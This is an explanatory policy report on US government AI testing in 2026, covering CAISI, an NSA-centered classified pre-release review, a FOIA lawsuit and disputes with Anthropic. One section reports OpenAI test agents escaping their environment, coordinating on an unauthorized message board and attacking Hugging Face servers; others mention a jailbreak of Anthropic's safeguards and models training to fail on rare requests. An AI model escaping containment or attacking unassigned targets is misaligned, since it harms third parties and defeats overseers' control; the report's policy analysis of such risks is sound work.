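Less than three weeks after the letter, CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment. Six days later, it and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into.

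A total and lasting ban on publication therefore didn't happen. Officials may have lifted the pause after a few weeks, or they may have exempted Chinese models. A pause that covered only American models would be nearly impossible to detect from outside, because CAISI was already publishing almost nothing about them.

In a narrower complaint, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 that CAISI had stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan required it to study them and publish as appropriate (Khanna, 2026). The July reports did leave this out. But the DeepSeek V4 report of May 1 had also left it out, more than a month before the reported order, so the order probably wasn't the original cause.

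By November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That is too broad for the whole year, since CAISI has kept publishing guidance on how to test, but it may well be true of assessments of particular models since July.

### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

CAISI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. A year earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* had put it at one-tenth. The estimates probably use different years and count different things, but both show that CAISI has far less money than the UK institute. Transformer's comparison of the two bodies also shows CAISI far behind in money and staff.

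If an experienced tester costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the center's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants a larger center with 80 to 150 technical staff. It estimates that this would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

Much of the setup money would pay for secure computers. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and whoever holds a copy has to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing it. The federation warns that without a secure enough facility, CAISI couldn't host such models. It would then have to turn down a company that offered complete access.

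The center has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to CyberScoop. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Turnover matters more for a voluntary program than for a regulator, because companies can refuse to hand over their models if they don't trust the people receiving them.

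### Building a chemistry test with Scale AI

With so little money, CAISI gets some of its tests by working with outside companies. In February 2025 the center announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. The government chose chemistry as the subject. The resulting test, DualChem, came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

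DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could be used to develop drugs or to poison people, whereas earlier tests mostly used plainly harmful requests. Scale kept the questions private.

Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error on a score of 67% is about 2 points, compared with 8 points on the 40 hacking challenges that the American institute gave o1 in 2024. DualChem can therefore detect smaller differences between models than the older test could.

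The results on refusals are more worrying than the accuracy scores. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to answer when the benefit was high and the risk low, and to refuse when the benefit was low and the risk high, as they should. Models often identified a dangerous use for a question and answered it anyway.

Scale isn't neutral, because Meta, which makes its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Outsiders also can't check whether the questions are fair, because they are private. CAISI's involvement helps with both problems, provided that its own staff examine the questions and the grading closely.

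### Measuring uplift

DualChem measures a model's knowledge and whether it will answer. The government mostly wants to know about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A high score on DualChem doesn't establish uplift, and NIST has warned that claims about an AI system's abilities often don't match what the test measured.

The direct way to measure uplift is to give the same harmless stand-in task to people with the model and similar people without it, then compare their results. GAO's covert test had no such comparison.

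uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

In an invented example, 14 of 40 novices succeed with the model (35%) and 8 of 40 succeed without it (20%). The uplift is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.10

or 10 points, so the difference could easily be luck. With 400 people in each group the standard error falls to about 3 points and the same result would be convincing, but recruiting and supervising 800 people could take longer than a company is willing to hold back a release. A benchmark like DualChem takes far less time, which is why testers keep using benchmarks despite their weaknesses.

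CAISI is trying to standardize this work. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) then announced CAISI's draft guide on uplift on November 24, 2026, with public comments due by February 22. Companies won't have to follow either guide. The uplift guide could still be useful if it leads companies to report results in the same way, because one company's "low uplift" may now be another's "moderate".

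### Deeper access or more independence

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that, under the agreements, CAISI has already tested unreleased models and tried American ones with their filters off. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised CAISI in May as the right place in government to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. The software industry naturally prefers testers who can't fine it, but OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which would be an odd request if it wanted weak testing.

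The objection is that CAISI will need the same companies to cooperate on the next model. If it publishes a harsh report, the company can cooperate less next time, perhaps by sending the model a week later or making fewer engineers available to answer questions. The testers would understand this without being threatened. There is no direct evidence that CAISI has softened a finding for this reason, but none would be expected because the findings are secret.

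CAISI's publications fit the objection, since it writes at length about models it can download and says little about those it has to request access to. But its official mission to assess foreign systems would produce the same pattern, as would a reasonable fear of publishing attack methods. Checking whether CAISI writes about American open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma 4, would help separate these explanations. CAISI can test those models without permission, so if it publishes nothing about them either, dependence on access can't be the whole reason.

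Pressure from higher in the government may be a bigger obstacle to publishing CAISI's findings than the need for consent. Consent probably isn't the main obstacle either, since the UK institute also depends on it and its findings about American models have still reached the public. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money wouldn't make up for altered findings.

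### The clearinghouse proposal

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists was among those who told the Associated Press that nonpartisan experts should do this work. In September 2026, she and Nicholas Garcia had proposed a system for this in the federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. Private auditors would do the testing. A federal clearinghouse would accredit them, hold them to minimum standards and decide which auditor examines which company. Fees from companies that chose to join would fund the system.

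The assignment rule is the best part of the plan. An auditor that a company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not get hired again. New York's hiring law has this weakness because it lets employers choose their own auditors. If the clearinghouse assigns the auditors, they no longer get more work by pleasing a developer.

CAISI, the UK institute and GAO have all tested models, and GAO did so without asking permission first. Garcia and Siegel Singh therefore overstate the problem when they write that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on companies' own tests or on outside testers the companies select. Their point is stronger for detailed testing before a release, because the developer usually decides who gets access.

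They also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is a reason to have private auditors do the testing. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so an administration that wanted gentler results could change the accreditation standards or replace the people who make the assignments.

Because the fees are optional, a developer that dislikes its assigned auditor could leave and hire its own. The plan would need something to discourage developers from leaving, such as customers or insurers who accept only the clearinghouse's audits, or a law that requires those audits.

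## The 2026 order on classified testing before release

On June 2, 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its May agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ordered a second voluntary testing program centered on the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's secret networks, decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to warrant a government review before release. Developers can refuse the review. The order makes the test itself classified, and the White House has also refused to publish the rules for taking part.

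### From 90 days to 30

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the order grew partly out of concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, which would help hospitals repair their systems but also help criminals break into them. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the public release and gave a preview to 150 organizations and experts in cyber defense so that they could start on repairs. No law required this, and the order offers other developers a similar sequence in which the government gets access first.

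A draft from May would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but the draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of the heads of AI companies, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had all spoken with him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. But the industry was divided, and Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order.

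Trump signed a nearly identical text 12 days later, with the 90 days cut to 30. Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because AI companies could now take part without delaying their releases. His argument is easy to put in numbers. If the government wants a model for W days, and the company has T days between finishing the model and its planned release to the first outside users, the review delays the release by

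max(0, W − T) days

If a company already spends 30 days on its own final checks, a 90-day government review would delay release by 60 days. A 30-day review would add no delay, provided the government accepts whatever version exists 30 days before release. If the company keeps changing the model until ten days before the planned release, testers can have the final version for only ten days unless the company delays the release.

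The order of events and Sacks's public satisfaction are fairly strong circumstantial evidence that industry pressure shortened the period. However, the accounts of the phone calls come from anonymous sources and don't show that anyone asked for 30 days specifically. A person in the industry also complained to Axios that the Treasury Department had no obvious expertise in AI security, but Treasury kept a leading role in the final order.

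Both versions set a maximum but no minimum, so even under the May draft a company could have offered ten days. The companies were presumably worried about what officials would come to expect. Thirty days is plenty for a repair like OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent, but short for work like the UK institute's months of testing OpenAI's biological safeguards.

### One model's path through section 3

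Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains the whole testing program. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set it up. They had to consult the director of NIST, among others. The section doesn't mention CAISI, even though CAISI's agreements already allow classified tests.

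Suppose a fictional company, Larkspur, is finishing a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It plans to give the model to a few trusted partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1.

| When | What happens | Can Larkspur decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Before August | Officials write a classified test of hacking ability and set the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model" | No, it has no say |
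| August | Larkspur asks whether its unfinished model is likely to count | Yes |
| August | The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials | No |
| August | Officials share their assessment with Larkspur "as appropriate" | It can't insist on seeing the assessment |
| September 1–30 | The government gets access to the model, under rules on secrecy, security and use | Yes, or it can offer fewer days |
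| September | Larkspur and the government choose trusted partners who will get the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure | Yes |
| October 1 | The partners get the model | Yes, Larkspur can skip this stage |
| November 1 | Larkspur releases the model to the public | It needs no permission under the order |

Some of the order's critics worried about the third row. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as quoted in Breaking Defense. He reads the order correctly, but it gives the NSA no way to obtain an unreleased model from an unwilling company. Before release, the NSA would have to judge Larkspur's model from outside information, such as the previous version's performance. After release, it could test the public product, as any customer could.

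The label also has little effect within the order. It makes the model eligible for the review and for early sharing with partners, and it may lead federal agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities get access to it. The label could have more effect outside the order if, for example, a regulator, an insurer or a government buyer started treating covered models differently.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to "other trusted partners", which can come before the public release, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Larkspur's model would reach the government 61 days before it reached the public, and the partners could spend the second month repairing their own systems. For a model like Mythos, the partners' early access may be the most useful part of the program, because it helps defenders even if nobody changes the model.

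Section 3 doesn't cover what should happen after an alarming result. The testers don't have to tell Larkspur which flaws they found, and Larkspur doesn't have to fix them or wait. If the government concluded on September 30 that the model could shut down a power grid, Larkspur could still give the model to partners the next morning without breaking the order.

Under the last clause of section 3, nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This is weaker than a ban, because officials can't cite section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order.

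### The framework that companies couldn't photograph

The administration finished the framework on time but didn't publish it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an unnamed White House official acknowledged that materials being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark, and outside observers had expected to read the rest.

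Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft before White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies on August 4. Nvidia staff also attended, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. They couldn't scan or photograph the document, so they have since had to work largely from memory.

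The public has learned about the framework's contents from people who attended or heard about these meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

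The review would also limit employees' access to the model. Protect Democracy, which is suing over the framework, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the review could make the model harder to fix, because engineers might not be able to use it. A limit on government employees would make more sense as a protection for the company's secrets.

Officials encouraged companies to send versions as close as possible to the public release. This avoids a repeat of 2024, when government testers had only an early version of o1, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

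Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. A company can add safeguards to a closed model after release or switch it off, but it can do neither once people have downloaded a model's weights, so testing before release matters more for open models. But the best open models were worse at hacking than the best closed ones in CAISI's July 2026 assessments, and many come from Chinese developers who would be unlikely to send them to the NSA. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

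A month later, companies still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026). One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies that they would know one when they built it. That may work for three or four leading companies that talk to the White House regularly, but it is much less useful to a start-up.

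It is also unclear whether allied governments can be trusted partners. In May, people in the industry asked whether sharing a model with the US government would stop them from sharing it with allies who wanted to run their own tests. The question was still open in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The answer matters to the UK institute, which also tests American models.

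### The NSA as tester and customer

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". He didn't name any companies or say whether one had given the agency an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). "Access" could mean a security test, an ordinary subscription or a copy running on the government's own computers.

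The ambiguity matters because the NSA also uses these models in its own work. A national security directive from that June ordered defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. The NSA was already experimenting with versions of Mythos. Current and former officials told the *New York Times*, whose reporting Defense One cites, that the agency was testing the defenses of American military networks and the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

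This experience probably makes the NSA a better judge of hacking ability than any other federal agency. As a tester, the NSA should want the developer to hear about every dangerous ability in an unreleased model, but as an intelligence agency it may want to use those abilities before anybody restricts them. The order allows for rules on how the government may use a model during the review, which could keep the two roles apart, but any such rules are in the unpublished framework.

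### The lawsuit over the rules

On August 7, Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework from four federal offices and to ask who was taking part and on what legal authority. One office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the four had produced a record by September 1, when the group sued.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls the program "a secret de facto regulatory regime". The group says it is seeking only the rules around the classified benchmark and the threshold, not the benchmark or threshold themselves. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the records would soon lose their value because each new model could go through the review before anyone outside had read the rules.

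The requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the same order created to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. Officials had said the clearinghouse depended on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and those protections were due to expire on September 30. Protect Democracy wanted Congress to see the clearinghouse's terms before deciding whether to renew the protections.

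The suit seemed to work at first. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, though Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides also reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on October 30 the government declined to produce the key documents despite the agreement.

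The October letter came with an index that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. The table is based on the description in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security, the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, internal deliberations |
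| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberations |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The first ground for withholding the framework, the national security exemption, applies only to properly classified information, but in August the White House official seemed to describe the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or a few of its seven pages may quote the secret threshold. In the second case, they would ordinarily have to release the rest, but according to the letter, they couldn't reasonably separate any of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

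The second record, the government's answer to the question of legal authority, is an unsigned draft order dated three days after Trump postponed the signing. A voluntary program needs less legal authority than a compulsory one, provided that companies can really refuse, so the lack of a signature matters less than it might seem.

The index also contains the best public evidence that part of the program is running. The 28 messages identify partners the government had cleared to get a covered model before release. According to the government, the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The first message dates from five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving early customers while the rules for doing so were still a draft. The messages don't show whether anybody had tested the models.

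### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, while officials were writing the framework, models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. This was an example of the risk the framework was meant to address. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, press accounts called it the first cyberattack that AI systems had both conceived and carried out.

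OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They reviewed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, August 26, explaining why its safeguards had failed and promising more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and closer monitoring.

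By early September, Axios was also reporting that an OpenAI agent had hacked a German wiki. Anthropic disclosed a further incident, which CBS News called "the fourth of its kind" in a video headline.

The framework would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, even if officials had finished it a month earlier. The agents escaped during internal testing, and the framework's review starts at most 30 days before a model goes to its first outside partners. Officials had also asked for nearly finished models. A developer may ask about a model "under development", but it would learn only whether the model counts as covered. The order does not provide for officials to inspect the company's own test environment.

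The benchmark also measures whether a model can hack when asked, which is different from what went wrong at Hugging Face. There, the agents attacked a target that nobody had given them, and OpenAI failed to contain them. A model could get the same score whether or not it would try to escape. A high score would be a good reason to tighten containment, but a company that builds such a model presumably runs its own hacking tests and already knows how well the model hacks.

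The secure storage and access logs might prevent an escape during the review, but the framework does little after one. Axios's sources said it contains no process for companies to report incidents publicly. In the same article, Axios noted that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, and that US state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face.

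Protect Democracy used the breach to argue against the secrecy. Outside researchers had publicly explained the breach within about six weeks, but they couldn't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure. The breach also supports the case for voluntary disclosure, since OpenAI let outsiders investigate and published an embarrassing account. But OpenAI chose to do so, and Hugging Face, a separate company, already knew about the attack. A company whose agents had damaged only its own systems could stay quiet much more easily.

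### Secret criteria and the missing subjects

Some critics say the order is too weak, and others say it is too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to control other aspects of AI, including content. Lennett quotes both. Their complaints are compatible, because a program can be too loose to stop a dangerous release and still give officials influence over companies that want to stay on good terms with the government.

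Secrecy makes that influence hard to check. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that classification gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. Smaller companies complain that their largest competitors have read the rules and they haven't. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

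The government's security argument for keeping the benchmark secret is convincing. Publishing the questions would let developers train on them and could show a foreign intelligence service which abilities the NSA considers dangerous. The argument is much less convincing for the rules on whom to contact, how long the review lasts and what officials may do with the model, because an attacker would gain little from knowing them.

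The argument from trade secrets similarly supports keeping the names of a company's early customers secret, but the government could still publish the criteria for choosing them. A list of the names would be valuable to competitors, and hackers could use it to find organizations that hold a powerful model. Without published criteria, a utility left off the list can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or nobody considered it.

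Supporters also argue that the program is fast and light-touch. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes it as an "early look" that creates no licensing regime. The administration got it ready in 60 days, whereas the Biden administration never finished its reporting rule. Speed has some value when new models appear every few weeks or months. The fast process, however, gave outsiders no chance to point out gaps, such as the lack of incident reporting, before the text was final.

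Another criticism is that the order's benchmark deals only with hacking, so a model wouldn't count as covered just because it could help somebody make a biological weapon. CAISI partly fills this gap by testing for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. The framework's reported definition also mentions national security risks in general, which might let officials look at more than hacking.

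No such backup exists for civil rights. The order creates no safeguards against discrimination and no enforceable rights for people whom AI harms, as Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out. Another agency would be better suited than the NSA to check whether a chatbot treats job applicants fairly, but none has that job. CAISI's mission doesn't mention bias, so a company could give the NSA and CAISI full access to a new model without either of them comparing how it treats different groups.

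The order also raises civil liberties concerns. A critic in Tech Policy Press objects that it gives the government early access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people without addressing privacy at all. Kosiba said in August that people at the NSA would always check that its use of AI complied with the law, but outsiders can't easily verify these internal checks.

### A proposal for outside assessors

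In October 2026, Mingyan Liu used the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) to propose two changes to the program. She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the NSA's formal role, because the order has three departments build the benchmark together, but the others will probably defer to the NSA on a classified test of hacking.

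Her first change would bring in federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These nonprofit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Federal officials would still make the final decision.

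The second change would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. The criteria would depend on what an organization does. A regional power company could then learn from them what it had to improve.

The plan for assessors deals well with pressure from AI developers. The laboratories' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. But they do depend on the government, and several of Liu's candidates have worked for the agencies that run the benchmark. A laboratory might hesitate to tell the NSA that its test was badly designed. Congress could reduce this problem by having the assessors also send their findings to its intelligence committees, whose members can read classified reports.

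Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the laboratories already have contracts and facilities. Time may be a bigger constraint than money, because if the assessors had to test each model themselves, they would need to share the 30 days with the NSA. The program had also lost 60 days before it began.

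## Government pressure on AI companies outside the testing programs

A developer can decline the NSA's review without breaking any law, but the U.S. government also buys AI, decides which AI its contractors may use, and controls exports. In 2026 it used these powers twice against Anthropic. It also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause a line of research, without a legal order.

### The supply-chain risk label

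The first dispute was over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's Claude models. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company's training and testing gave it reason to think Claude was unsafe for either use.

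On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of federal work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as indispensable.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission cut off Claude within days. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief*.

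The formal designation followed on March 3. It rested on two statutes with different procedures for court challenges, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained, so Anthropic sued twice. The table draws on the California order, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
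|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on protecting national security systems from sabotage | A 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
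| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November |

No test result triggered the designation. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, but the Pentagon didn't discuss in its file on the decision why those tests would miss a hidden flaw. A four-page memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

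Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the record didn't show that anyone had considered one. On March 4, a day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

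The appeals court judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing authorized work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). This fear has some technical basis, because a developer could train a model to fail on rare requests that testers never try, but any developer could do this, not only Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

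For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, despite the California ruling. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

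### The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. On June 12, it received an export control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The Commerce Department imposed the limits, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, though news reports sometimes attribute them to the White House. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, which would explain why the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

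The company turned off both models for all its customers, including Americans, presumably because it couldn't check every customer's nationality that evening. Its other models stayed available. The limits also affected the government's own experts, with parts of the NSA losing access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

Officials had reportedly found ways around Anthropic's safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*), and this seems to have prompted the directive. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details, but that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which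 it said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic red-team Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the new technique minor, and a method that uncovers trivial flaws in a demonstration may uncover serious ones later. Without knowing the government's reasons, outsiders can't tell which description is closer to the truth.

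A ban based on nationality also fitted the problem poorly, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Such a ban would have left much of the danger in place even if Anthropic had applied it exactly. Anthropic could not do so, and in practice the directive worked as a recall. Officials may have chosen export controls because they were the quickest power available.

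Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government let some American companies use Mythos again on June 26. Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the limits on both models after reviewing its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

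Anthropic could have sued, but it would have had fewer legal grounds than in the Pentagon case. The usual statute for such controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic therefore probably couldn't have challenged the directive as arbitrary, though it could still have brought constitutional claims. Time was the bigger obstacle, because the June limits lasted only 18 days. In the supply-chain dispute, Anthropic won its first court order 23 days after the designation, which is quick for a federal court.

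The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm advised developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality. A company that could check nationality could comply with a similar directive without turning off its model for Americans.

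### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects bank logins and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some types of encryption, and the companies told the government.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says that Google also reported progress, though less of it, and that the three companies had informed both the NSA and CAISI. The companies hadn't broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

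On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it by the next day, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei attributed the request to the Trump administration and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. On December 8 the NSA pushed back on the reports, saying it wasn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

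In their joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies justified their tests as a way to give defenders time to act, and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were withholding their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

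Some of these steps would serve the purpose of the reported request. If fewer people have access to the findings, a foreign intelligence service has fewer chances to steal them, whether or not the research continues.

In this case a test result did lead to action, although it came from the companies' own tests. Defenders also benefited. On December 2, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to newer encryption, and both companies brought forward their own move by years, to the first half of 2027. Voluntary disclosure helped because officials without access to the unreleased models would have had trouble finding the weaknesses themselves.

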